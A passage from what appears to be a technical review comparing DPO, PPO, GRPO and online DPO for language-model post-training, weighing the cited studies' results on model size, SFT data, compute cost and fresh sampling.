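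The over-optimisation study provides evidence that direct methods work better on larger models, but it trained no RLHF policies, so RLHF may benefit from size just as much. Quality under direct methods rose and then fell, which looked similar to the over-optimisation earlier work had found in RLHF. Better pretraining does not seem to remove the problem, since the same rise and fall appeared with the newer Gemma 2 2B on a dialogue dataset.

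### Small models with better pretraining

With newer base models, preference training helps at smaller sizes. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on one of their three datasets, it won 60% of comparisons with the SFT targets after DPO and 65% after KTO. None of their earlier models of 7 billion parameters or fewer had reached 50%. The comparison is rough because the Mistral runs used less varied data. Gorbatovski and colleagues also found a benefit with Llama 3.1 8B, where the best direct methods won nearly three times as many comparisons as SFT alone.

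Whether newer models can skip SFT depends on the method. For Llama 3 8B, Ethayarajh and colleagues report a win rate on AlpacaEval 2 of 11.3% with KTO alone and 10.6% with SFT first. On GSM8K, KTO scored 57.9% alone and 60.2% with SFT first. The smallest size at which KTO works without SFT has therefore fallen from 13 billion parameters to 8 billion or fewer, perhaps with a small loss in mathematics.

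DPO shows no comparable change. Wang and colleagues found that in mathematics, spending the whole budget on preference pairs consistently did worse than any other split, and they left that option out of their analysis of unequal label prices. When Raghavendra and colleagues varied model size, DPO without SFT had some success at 8 billion parameters, mainly on style tasks.

Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *DiaTool-DPO*, tested the same question on tool use, where a model calls outside software for a user. Each of their 16,794 pairs contrasts a good way for a conversation to go with a bad one, such as asking for a missing detail instead of making it up. They used a variant of DPO adjusted for conversations of different lengths. The table gives the average of four scores, each between 0 and 1, for making tool calls, reporting the results, asking for missing details and declining requests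 that no available tool can meet.

| Model | DPO variant alone | SFT alone | SFT, then DPO variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company model, 3.1 billion parameters | 0.457 | 0.791 | 0.818 |
| Company model, 8 billion parameters | 0.614 | 0.856 | 0.868 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.199 | 0.816 | 0.904 |

The test was in Korean, which Llama could not handle well without SFT, so the two company models give the fairer comparison. Skipping SFT lowered the average by 0.36 at 3.1 billion parameters and by 0.25 at 8 billion. Having 2.6 times as many parameters made up for only some of the missing SFT. After DPO alone, the larger model still scored well below the smaller model after SFT alone.

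The separate scores show that size did help with asking for missing details. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.833 on this with or without SFT, while the smaller model scored 0.528 without SFT and 0.833 with it. But the larger model was still much worse at making correct tool calls without SFT, scoring 0.314 compared with 0.886 with it. The preference pairs teach the model when to ask and when to act, but it probably has to learn the exact form of a call from examples. Jung and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so small differences in the table may be noise.

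In one experiment, a very small model did almost as well with DPO alone as with SFT. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to judge whether two questions mean the same thing. It reached 89.9% accuracy with SFT, 89.5% with DPO alone and 90.1% with SFT followed by DPO. Each figure comes from a single run.

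The task explains why DPO could manage alone. There were only two possible answers, and each preference pair consisted of the correct label and the wrong one. Let $z$ be the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the wrong one. Because the two probabilities add up to 1, the probability of the correct label is $\sigma(z)$, and the losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\log\sigma(z), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta z).$$

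The second formula uses DPO as Feng and Yang write it, without a reference model. The two losses differ only by the factor $\beta$, so DPO alone was almost the same training as SFT. Feng and Yang similarly attribute the result to how closely the preference signal resembled the supervised one. Success on this task is weak evidence that a small model could learn to write open-ended answers from preference pairs alone.

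### Rankings that change with size

Increasing model size can also change which method performs best. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained four sizes of Qwen 2.5 on GSM8K. All four started as Instruct models, which had already been post-trained, so "SFT" in the table means additional supervised fine-tuning. The preference pairs came from the models' own answers to the 7,473 training problems. Li ran GRPO only on the two smallest models.

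| GSM8K accuracy | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| SFT | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |
| GRPO | 32.5% | 58.0% | – | – |

At 1.5 billion parameters, SFT beat DPO by 5 points and SimPO by 16. At 7 billion, the order reversed, with SimPO 9 points ahead of SFT and DPO in between. Judging by these results, a direct method is worth using only with a large model, which would strongly support the half of the claim about model size.

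Most of the reversal disappears under a more lenient scoring rule, which accepts the right number wherever it appears. The table counts an answer only if it appears in a set format. At 7 billion parameters, SFT scores 3.9 points higher under the lenient rule and SimPO 4.9 points lower, at about 80.3% and 80.9%. Nearly all of SimPO's lead therefore came from how it presented its answers. The odd results at 3 billion have the same cause, since the untrained model scored 62.9% under the lenient rule.

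Li attributes the reversal to size rather than to LoRA, which only the 7-billion-parameter runs had to use. At 3 billion parameters, LoRA and full fine-tuning gave almost the same results. However, there was no full fine-tuning run at 7 billion for comparison, and Feng and Yang found that LoRA reduced their small model's accuracy by more than the difference between SFT and DPO. Every method and size used the same learning rate, which may also have favoured some of them. SFT raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score by only 0.6 points.

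The ranking also depends on the task. At 1.5 billion parameters, the five methods Li compared differed by 19 points on GSM8K but by only 0.5 points on a harder mathematics test. Their scores on three tests of general reasoning were equally close, so the ranking is of little use to a developer who wants a better general assistant.

Li's comparison between GRPO and DPO bears more directly on the cost question. With a model of 0.5 billion parameters, GRPO scored 1.5 points below DPO. With 1.5 billion, it scored 8.9 points above DPO, a gap far larger than the variation between repeated runs. Li attributes this to the larger model solving enough problems to learn from its own correct answers. If that is right, moving to a larger model can widen the advantage of reinforcement learning. The theory of policies that are too small predicts the opposite, but it concerns reward models trained on preferences,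 whereas GRPO here learned from checked answers. A later section describes experiments in which PPO's gains on code also grew with model size.

Because the ranking of methods can change with model size, a small model may be a poor guide to whether DPO is the right method, but it may still be a good guide to how much SFT to use with DPO. Wang and colleagues cite Li's result as a reason to doubt that the best division of a labelling budget would carry over from small models to large ones. In their experiments, which compared divisions of the budget within one method, the near-optimal range did carry over. The single best split carried over less reliably, especially in the Qwen 2.5 family.

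### A larger model or more reinforcement learning

Two studies from 2026 examine whether a fixed amount of compute is better used on a larger model or on more reinforcement learning. Wilhelm and Kao trained Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics with GRPO, keeping the FLOPs roughly equal, so the larger models got fewer updates.

No model size or division of the compute budget was best in every case. When a 3-billion-parameter model was trained with rewards from fixed rules, the runs with the highest training reward used about 72% of their compute to update the policy. That share fell to about 44% when a separate 7-billion-parameter model scored the reasoning steps, because the scoring used part of the budget. This second setup is closer to RLHF, which also runs a reward model. The best division changed again when Wilhelm and Kao judged the same 3-billion-parameter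 runs by final-answer accuracy or reasoning quality instead of by training reward.

The effect of dividing the compute differently was small compared with the noise, so a developer could not safely choose a model size from these results. In the runs that varied model size, predicting the same average reward for every division gave a lower error on held-out runs than any fitted curve. Each model wrote only two answers per problem, and the final tests used 250 problems from each of two benchmarks.

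Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, included pretraining in the compute budget. Varying the amount of pretraining widely takes too much compute with ordinary language models, so they used chess. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and ran GRPO on chess puzzles. A model received a reward only if every move in its solution was correct. For four of the model sizes, they started reinforcement learning from checkpoints with different amounts of pretraining and looked for the best result at each total budget.

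At small budgets, nearly all the compute belonged in pretraining, because reinforcement learning could do little with a weak model. As the budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose, from 5% to 32% for the model with 20 million parameters. Longer pretraining also made reinforcement learning more productive. Over the range of the experiments, the puzzle score after reinforcement learning followed

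$$R(C) = R_{\mathrm{ref}} + B\,\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{C}{C_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right),$$

where $C$ is the compute used for reinforcement learning and $R_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the score at a reference amount $C_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Each tenfold increase in compute adds $B$ to the score. The value of $B$ rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. A language model with 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern on mathematics, after 10 billion to 200 billion tokens of pretraining.

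These shares apply when the model gets one attempt at each puzzle. When Shen and colleagues counted a puzzle as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, reinforcement learning added little for the larger models, and additional pretraining often helped more. Reinforcement learning is therefore less worthwhile for a product that can check several answers and keep the best one.

Both studies relied mostly on rewards that a program can check. A reward model trained on human preferences is easier to exploit, so further reinforcement learning against it may stop helping much sooner. Neither study included DPO or another direct method, so their results help a developer decide how much to invest in reinforcement learning but don't show whether a larger model trained with DPO could match a smaller one trained with RLHF.

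### Measuring the extra size

A direct test would train models with both methods on the same data and compare the sizes at which they reach the same quality. Let $N_D(q)$ and $N_R(q)$ be the number of parameters that a direct method and RLHF, respectively, need to reach quality $q$. The direct method needs a larger model if $k = N_D(q)/N_R(q)$ is greater than 1. Measuring $k$ requires base models from one family, identical SFT data and preference pairs, and separate tuning for each method at each size.

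Two sizes are enough for a first estimate. Suppose that RLHF scores $R_1$ on a model with $N_1$ parameters, and that DPO scores $D_1$ on the same model and $D_2$ on a larger one with $N_2$. If $R_1$ lies between the two DPO scores, and DPO's score rises steadily with the logarithm of model size, then

$$k \approx \left(\frac{N_2}{N_1}\right)^{(R_1-D_1)/(D_2-D_1)}.$$

If DPO scores 60 on the smaller model and 66 on one twice the size, and RLHF scores 62 on the smaller model, $k$ is about 1.26. In the worked example, DPO's compute saving over one-pass PPO disappeared when $k$ reached 1.4, so at 1.26 DPO would still take less compute to train. If RLHF scored 64 instead, $k$ would be about 1.59 and DPO would take more compute. Running RLHF on the larger model as well would show whether the gap between the methods shrinks or grows with size.

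No experiment in this section supplies these numbers. Li's experiment comes closest, but it used reinforcement learning only at the two smaller sizes, and the 7-billion-parameter model scored higher before any further training than the 1.5-billion-parameter model did after GRPO. Format errors also make the scores jump from one size to the next, so we can't interpolate between them.

Making up even a small shortfall with a larger model could be expensive, because developers usually choose from released models. The Qwen 2.5 models in these studies have 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, so each is at least twice as large as the one before. If DPO needed 26% more parameters than RLHF, a developer starting from the 7-billion-parameter model would have to use the 14-billion-parameter one. Training that model with DPO would cost more than RLHF with one PPO pass but less than RLHF with four,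 and serving each token would cost twice as much.

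## Experiments that compare DPO and PPO on the same preference data

How much extra SFT data or model size DPO needs to match RLHF depends on the gap between them when both start from the same model and learn from the same preference pairs. In the main studies from 2024, DPO scored about one point lower than RLHF on general benchmarks and trailed by much more on programming problems. In several earlier and later comparisons, DPO matched or beat RLHF.

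### General benchmarks

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* contains the broadest comparison. The team trained Tulu 2 13B, an SFT version of Llama 2, with each method on five preference datasets, using at most 60,908 pairs from each. For PPO, they first trained a reward model of the same size on those pairs, then used it to train the policy on the same prompts. The scores are averages over six benchmark categories. The SFT model scored 56.8.

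| Preference data | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange (votes on a question-and-answer site) | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 (public votes on chatbot answers) | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| Anthropic dialogues (human judgements) | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
| Nectar (synthetic) | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback (synthetic) | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

PPO outperformed DPO on all five datasets, by 0.7 points on average, and the team reports that the difference is statistically significant. A second PPO run on UltraFeedback with the same settings scored 61.7 rather than 62.2, so noise could account for much of PPO's lead on any one dataset.

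PPO's largest average lead in any category was 2.9 points in coding, where it led on every dataset. Its 2.3-point lead in safety came entirely from Chatbot Arena, where the team suspects that voters preferred toxic answers. Training on those votes cut the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. On the other four datasets, DPO was very slightly safer. DPO led in truthfulness by 2.5 points on average, mostly because of an 8-point lead on Nectar, but PPO was more truthful on UltraFeedback. PPO led in reasoning by 1.3 points, perhaps because its models wrote out their working more often.

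The choice of preference data mattered much more than the choice of algorithm. Across 14 datasets, DPO's average ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, and the best dataset raised instruction following by more than 8 points over SFT and truthfulness by more than 12. UltraFeedback scores each response overall and on several separate qualities. Choosing the preferred response by the average of the separate scores, instead of the overall score, raised DPO's result from 60.3 to 61.0. Better labels on the same responses therefore matched PPO's average gain over DPO. At the price Raghavendra and colleagues paid for GPT-4o's judgements, labelling 61,000 pairs costs about \$67 per quality judged, far less than the \$1,250 that DPO saves in the highest earlier estimate.

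In *Unpacking*, the strength of the models that wrote the UltraFeedback responses made little difference. This is hard to reconcile with Pan and colleagues' finding that better preferred responses greatly raised DPO's win rate. Both results may be right, because Pan and colleagues changed one response in each pair and measured chat quality, while *Unpacking* changed the source of both responses and averaged scores across many skills.

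Using a larger reward model for RLHF also helped only slightly. A 70-billion-parameter reward model raised PPO's average on UltraFeedback from 62.2 to 62.8, and most of the gain came from GSM8K, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%. The larger model was clearly better at choosing among answers, but this did little to improve the policy PPO trained. When each reward model picked the best of 16 answers from the SFT model, the larger one raised the average by 10.3 points and the smaller one by 5.8.

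PPO can also learn from unlabelled prompts, which offline DPO cannot do. PPO training on GSM8K's training questions with a 70-billion-parameter reward model raised test accuracy from 46% to 62%. For a developer with one narrow goal, this could save the cost of collecting new preference pairs. However, adding mathematics and coding prompts to the general mixture did not raise the overall average.

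A better base model made up for DPO's disadvantage, perhaps more easily than a larger one would have. With Llama 3 8B, the average was 64.1 after DPO and 64.9 after PPO with a reward model of the same size. (The paper's text describes DPO as the better method here, but PPO scored higher.) DPO on this newer, smaller model beat PPO on Llama 2 13B by 1.9 points. PPO also benefited from the newer model and still led DPO by 0.8 points.

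### Dialogue

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* reports a larger gap in dialogue, though on weaker evidence. The team trained Llama 2 7B with each method on the Anthropic dialogues and asked GPT-4 to compare the two models' answers to 100 queries. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and inconsistent verdicts counted as ties. PPO won 42 comparisons and DPO won 30, with 28 ties. If the methods were equally good, a lead this large would occur about one time in five. Human raters preferred PPO by 45% to 29%, but they agreed with GPT-4's verdicts only 60% of the time.

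The gap was smaller when each model was compared with the preferred responses in the dataset: PPO won 57% of comparisons and DPO won 55%. The difference was much clearer under a separate reward model that neither method had used in training, which scored PPO at 0.718, DPO at 0.611 and the SFT model at 0.532. Changing $\beta$ did not help DPO close this gap. By the earlier operation count, RLHF used 3.5 times as much compute as DPO after SFT.

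On this measure, more varied preference data made up for using DPO instead of PPO. PPO's reward fell to 0.602 when the training data included only one subset of the dialogues, which concerned helpfulness. DPO trained on the full dataset scored slightly higher.

### Programming problems

On code, the gap between DPO and PPO was large and grew with model size. The same team fine-tuned Code Llama models on APPS, a set of programming problems with tests. PPO received a reward of 10 for a program that passed every test and 0 otherwise. DPO needs preference pairs, so the team used an iterative version that labels programs sampled from the model. If all five sampled programs failed, the team used a correct solution from the dataset as the preferred response. The table gives the share of problems that at least one of five programs solved.

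| Model and training | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, SFT | 30.0% | 7.8% | 2.8% |
| 7 billion, iterative DPO | 20.9% | 3.4% | 1.3% |
| 7 billion, PPO | 29.4% | 7.6% | 2.4% |
| 13 billion, SFT | 33.7% | 8.7% | 3.6% |
| 13 billion, iterative DPO | 33.0% | 8.0% | 2.8% |
| 13 billion, PPO | 36.4% | 11.5% | 4.6% |
| 34 billion, SFT | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| 34 billion, iterative DPO | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% |
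| 34 billion, PPO | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

At 7 billion parameters, PPO did slightly worse than SFT alone. At 34 billion, its solve rate was 5 to 8 points higher than SFT's at every level of difficulty. Iterative DPO did worse than SFT at every size.

These scores allow a rough estimate of $k$, the size of a DPO model divided by the size of an RLHF model of the same quality. PPO's results at 7 billion parameters lie between those of iterative DPO at 7 and 13 billion, so $k$ is between 1.5 and 1.8 by the formula from the previous section. At 13 billion, PPO scored higher than iterative DPO at 34 billion on all three levels, so $k$ is above 2.6. In the worked example, the larger DPO model cancelled the compute saving when $k$ reached 1.4 with one PPO pass and 2.4 with four.

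Those ratios probably overstate the disadvantage of using DPO, because a developer who saw these results would stop after SFT. A 34-billion-parameter model trained only with SFT beat a 13-billion-parameter model trained with PPO on introductory problems, though not on harder ones. PPO also ran for 16 epochs, while the team stopped DPO after one because it was making the model worse.

The APPS experiments also contain the clearest evidence that DPO depends more than PPO on supervised data. DPO solved 12.8% of problems overall when its reference was the 13-billion-parameter SFT model, but only 0.24% when its reference was the pretrained model. PPO's score fell only from 15.1% to 13.8%, so PPO without SFT on the task still did better than DPO with it. The conference slides for *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* advise DPO users to add a round of SFT on the preferred answers. The experiment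 has only two conditions, so it cannot show how many SFT examples DPO needed. PPO also learned from the tests instead of the preference-trained reward model used in standard RLHF.

DPO did much worse than PPO on CodeContests, a harder set of competition problems. Each model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and submitted ten that passed the public tests. The 34-billion-parameter SFT model solved 15.2% of the problems this way, PPO raised that to 22.4%, and iterative DPO lowered it to 3.2%. Ordinary DPO, which trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, solved none and wrote meaningless fragments of code. Since the SFT model could already solve some of these problems, DPO must have damaged it. The result suggests that DPO can be unstable, but it provides little evidence about how much additional data or a larger model would have helped.

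### Why code differs from chat

The dialogue experiments come much closer than the programming ones to comparing DPO and PPO on the same preference data. In dialogue, PPO's reward model learned only from the original preference pairs, so both methods draw on the same information about what people prefer. In programming, tests provide a new and nearly perfect label for every program the model writes. PPO's 16 epochs on APPS therefore gave it far more labelled data than DPO had, at no labelling cost.

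Errors also matter more in code than in chat, because one wrong line usually makes a program fail, while a chat answer with one weak sentence may still be good. To write working programs, a model has to learn to avoid or recover from its own typical mistakes, which a fixed dataset may not contain. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes this as a structural weakness of offline preference training, which can correct only the mistakes that appear in the collected comparisons.

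Over-optimisation is also a greater risk with a learned reward. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* ran PPO for three epochs and found that the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 kept rising, but instruction following on IFEval peaked after half an epoch and GSM8K accuracy after one. More sampling against a reward model can therefore make a policy worse in ways that one chat benchmark won't reveal. Tests written for a programming problem are harder to exploit, so extra training against them is more likely to help.

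### Comparisons that favour DPO

In the 2023 paper that introduced DPO, the method outperformed PPO at summarising Reddit posts, with little tuning of $\beta$. Both methods started from the same SFT version of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57%, each at its best sampling temperature. When people compared the two methods' summaries directly, they chose DPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had seen in preference training, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%.

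A weak PPO baseline may explain part of this result. In the APPS experiments with 34 billion parameters, PPO at first solved only 18.0% of introductory problems, less than half the SFT model's score. Three changes raised that to 44.4%:

- Normalising the advantages, PPO's estimates of how much better each token turned out than expected, brought the score back to 38.1%.
- Increasing the batch from 64 responses to a larger size raised it to 42.3%.
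- Letting the reference model slowly follow the policy, instead of staying frozen, added the last 2.1 points.

*Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) similarly concludes from the literature that PPO generally matches human preferences better but needs these extra techniques. In dialogue, the techniques mattered much less. They raised PPO's reward only from 0.706 to 0.718, and even untuned PPO scored well above DPO. Poor tuning could therefore plausibly explain the 2023 summarisation result, but nobody has shown that it does.

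Some later comparisons also find DPO level with PPO or slightly ahead. *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* (2025) compares the methods under differential privacy, which adds noise to training so that the model reveals little about any single example. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, DPO reached a reward of 1.88 and PPO 1.85. The paper reports that DPO's lead widened as the privacy requirement became stricter, possibly because PPO's many components make it more sensitive to the added noise. Few developers train under these conditions.

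*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) reports mixed results on small models. PPO scored 0.24 higher than DPO with SmolLM-3B and 0.22 lower with Llama-3.2-3B. Average scores for these models ranged from about 4.7 to 6.5. DPO scored higher in coding with both models, the opposite of the pattern at 13 billion parameters. Neither method moved either model far from its starting score, so the comparison was unlikely to detect a difference between the methods.

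Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026) report the most striking result in DPO's favour in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, though they compared DPO with GRPO rather than PPO. They trained Qwen3-8B on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. With DPO, the model learned from correct and incorrect solutions. With GRPO, it sampled eight answers to each problem and received a reward for each correct one.

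| Accuracy on MATH | 100 examples | 500 examples | 7,500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 44% | 61% | 72% |
| GRPO | 49% | 70% | 48% |
| DPO | 67–71% | 74% | 78% |

Xu and colleagues attribute GRPO's low score with 7,500 examples to missing training signals. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for its group, so it learns nothing when all the answers are right or all are wrong. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ and the group has $K$ answers, the probability of this is

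$$p^K + (1-p)^K.$$

All eight answers are wrong less than 1% of the time when $p$ is one half, but 66% of the time when $p$ is 0.05. The paper argues that a model trained with GRPO increasingly produces correct answers on problems it can already solve, while $p$ falls towards zero on the rest. DPO avoids this problem because its dataset contains a correct solution whether or not the model could find one.

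The mechanism is sound, and it fits PPO's failure to improve the smallest model on APPS, where most attempts at the harder problems earned no reward. It doesn't fully explain why GRPO did so much worse with 7,500 problems than with 500. The runs used LoRA and an effective batch size of only four, which may have made GRPO unstable. Xu and colleagues did not match the methods' compute either.

It is also unclear what the percentages measure. Elsewhere, the paper defines held-out accuracy as how often the model gives a correct solution a higher probability than an incorrect one. If the MATH scores use this definition, they measure exactly what DPO trains a model to do, and a model could score well without being able to solve the problems. Li's experiment graded the models' own answers, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 8.9 points higher with GRPO than with DPO.

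*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of the theory and the experiments, recommends PPO when the preference data cover too few kinds of response and the developer can afford four to eight times the training cost. For most other users it recommends SimPO. The review cites *Unpacking DPO and PPO* as evidence that DPO can match PPO when the preference data are good. That study's results suggest otherwise, because PPO's lead was as large on UltraFeedback, the best dataset it used, as on any other.

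### Comparing the methods at equal cost

No published comparison appears to give DPO and PPO the same amount of compute. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* compares only their performance and does not measure how much compute each method uses relative to the other. The average gap of 0.7 points it reports is therefore between DPO and a method that uses more compute, and it does not show what DPO could have achieved with the same amount.

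One of their side experiments comes close to comparing DPO and PPO at equal training time. On UltraFeedback, DPO scored 61.0 after 9 hours of training, and the standard PPO run scored 61.7 after 60 hours. Generating responses to 512 prompts at a time instead of 64 cut PPO's time to 12 hours, but the policy then learned from slightly outdated responses and scored 61.1, only 0.1 points above DPO.

Even then, the two methods did not use equal compute. The reward model took another 10 hours, so the faster RLHF run needed about 22 hours, and DPO may have run on half as many chips. Sampling four responses to each prompt recovered part of the lost score, reaching 61.4 after 32 hours. The scores in this comparison differ by at most 0.7 points, little more than the half-point difference between the two standard PPO runs, so the experiment suggests but doesn't establish that PPO's lead depends on long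 training.

The result could depend on whether the methods are matched on FLOPs or on training time. In this study, DPO made three passes over the pairs, while the reward model and PPO made one pass each. By the earlier count, DPO used $48NT$ FLOPs per pair and RLHF used $32NT$, a third fewer. RLHF still took much longer because generation accounted for more than 95% of PPO's training time. Matching on FLOPs would therefore have allowed more RLHF training, and matching on time would have allowed more DPO training.

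A fair test would give both methods the same total budget, in dollars or in hours on the same hardware, and PPO would use efficient generation software. The budget would cover reward-model training, failed runs and any data bought for only one method. Some models would go through standard RLHF, while others would use DPO and spend the saving on more SFT examples, a larger base model or better preference labels. Testing each option at two or more model sizes and with several amounts of SFT data would show which one closes the gap between DPO and PPO at the lowest cost. Each run would need to be repeated, because the gap on general benchmarks is close to the noise.

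A cost comparison should also include tuning. The two 2024 teams searched different settings for DPO and PPO, and neither team matched the cost of the two searches. Giving both methods the same number of runs would favour PPO, since each of its runs costs more. Suppose a budget pays for either 20 DPO runs or two PPO runs, and scores under different settings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of half a point. The expected best score is then about 0.93 points above the mean for 20 runs and 0.28 for two. Tuning alone would give DPO a 0.65-point advantage, almost as much as PPO's average lead. On APPS, where PPO's score ranged from 18.0% to 44.4% depending on its settings, two runs might not be enough to find any that work.

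## Experiments that add freshly sampled responses to direct alignment

Besides buying more SFT data or using a larger model, a developer can try to close the gap between DPO and RLHF by creating new preference pairs during training. The current model generates responses, a reward model or another language model judges them, and the DPO loss stays the same. In most experiments this closes much of the gap, but it also brings back most of the cost that DPO avoids.

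### One round of sampling

In each round, the current policy generates $m$ responses to each prompt. A reward model or judge scores them, and the developer pairs the best response with the worst, or a correct answer with an incorrect one if a program can check answers. DPO then trains the policy on these pairs, and the next round starts from the updated policy. Some developers also replace the reference model with a recent copy of the policy.

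The variants differ in how often the model that writes the responses receives the policy's latest weights. In online DPO this happens after every update, and in semi-online DPO after every few updates. Iterative DPO usually trains on a whole dataset before generating a new one.

The table applies the earlier operation counts to one prompt, in units of $NT$, with a reward model the same size as the policy.

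| Operation | Offline DPO | Online DPO, 2 responses | Online DPO, 8 responses | PPO, one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating responses | – | 4 | 16 | 2 |
| Scoring responses | – | 4 | 16 | 2 |
| Running the reference model | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Running and training the value model | – | – | – | 8 |
| Training the policy | 12 | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| **Total** | **16** | **24** | **48** | **20** |

The total for online DPO is $4m + 16$. Like RLHF, online DPO with a reward model generates and scores responses, so it is direct alignment only in its loss function. It doesn't need a value model, because DPO compares two responses directly and needs no prediction of the reward. With eight responses, online DPO takes half as many operations as GRPO, which trains on all eight. If no suitable reward model exists, training one adds a one-time $12NT$ operations per preference pair.

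### How often the responses need refreshing

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the refresh rate while keeping the starting model fixed. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on mathematics problems, where a program checked the answers, and separately on requests people had sent to ChatGPT, where an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the responses. GPT-4o judged responses on the two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

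| Training | Sampling model refreshed | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4% | 32.0% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.7% | 39.4% | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 100 updates | 58.9% | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 10 updates | 57.2% | 61.1% | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 5 updates | – | 58.5% | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | Every update | 58.7% | 62.8% | 50.4 |
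| GRPO | Every update | 58.1% | 59.1% | 54.3 |

(Two column headings in the paper's chat table are swapped. The scores here follow its other table, which repeats some of them.)

In mathematics, refreshing every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing after every update. Chat training needed more frequent refreshing and was too unstable to use at intervals of 100. The chat runs used only 1,000 prompts in batches of 32, so 100 updates meant about three passes over the same prompts. GRPO had the highest Arena-Hard score with GPT-4o as judge but scored below all three fresh-sampling versions of DPO with an older GPT-4 as judge, so it's unclear from this experiment which method is better.

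The offline model in this experiment trained on responses from the same Llama model that it started from, so its outputs initially matched the preference data. It still finished far behind. Extra SFT to match the policy to the data could not have closed this gap, because the mismatch appeared only later, as training changed the policy while the responses stayed the same.

Lanchantin and colleagues also report scores for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct without further training, which allows a rough comparison with a larger model. It scored 67.2% on Math500, 43.5% on AlpacaEval 2 and 56.4 on Arena-Hard. Online DPO closed a little over half the gap between the smaller and larger models on Math500 and most of it on Arena-Hard, and the smaller model passed the larger one on AlpacaEval 2. But the smaller model was trained against a reward model for chat quality, and its responses grew longer during that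 training. The AlpacaEval 2 score corrects for length but may not remove every benefit of training for that kind of judge.

Training on chat alone also reduced the Math500 score from 47.4% to 35.0%. A run that mixed chat and mathematics scored 57.3% on Math500 and 65.6% on AlpacaEval 2, so a developer can avoid this loss by including both kinds of prompt. Adding mathematics prompts raises the cost, because DPO can't use a mathematics prompt when the sampled answers are all right or all wrong. This was the case for roughly half of the mathematics prompts in each batch of the mixed run.

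Keeping training stable also took some work. In mathematics, responses could shrink until performance collapsed unless the team updated the reference model along with the sampling model. Training also diverged suddenly, and the team had to change an optimiser setting to prevent this. Offline DPO needs little tuning, but the online version may therefore need more.

### Earlier evidence on why offline training falls behind

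Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind made this gap prominent with *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). They trained models with the IPO loss on four preference datasets. The offline version used the responses in each dataset. The online version sampled responses from the current policy and labelled them with a preference model trained on the same pairs, so it used no additional human judgements.

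At the same KL divergence from the SFT model, online training generally gave better results, and its peak was higher on all four datasets. The difference was largest for summarisation and helpfulness. The team pooled offline results from many settings but used a single group of settings online, which gave offline training a tuning advantage. They did not equalise compute, so two runs with the same KL divergence may have used very different amounts of it.

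Tang and colleagues found that neither the wider coverage of online data nor the low quality of some offline responses convincingly explained the gap. Offline policies were better than online ones at telling which of two responses people preferred, but they wrote worse responses. Larger policies did not remove the gap either, which is evidence against using model size as a substitute for fresh samples. The experiments used T5X models, which were not the strongest of the time, and IPO rather than PPO.

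Using responses close to those of the SFT model did improve offline training. Tang and colleagues compare this to the first stage of an online run. Lanchantin and colleagues' offline model already had that benefit, so their results suggest one early batch of fresh responses captures only part of the gain.

Fresh samples also helped in a small experiment outside language. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) applied DPO to a model that predicts protein structures, with 100, 500 or 1,000 calls to a scoring function. Online and offline DPO performed about equally at 100 calls. At 1,000, online DPO averaged 0.71 on a structural similarity scale from 0 to 1, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 at every budget. The comparison covers one protein, but both methods had the same number of labels at each budget, so extra labels don't explain the difference.

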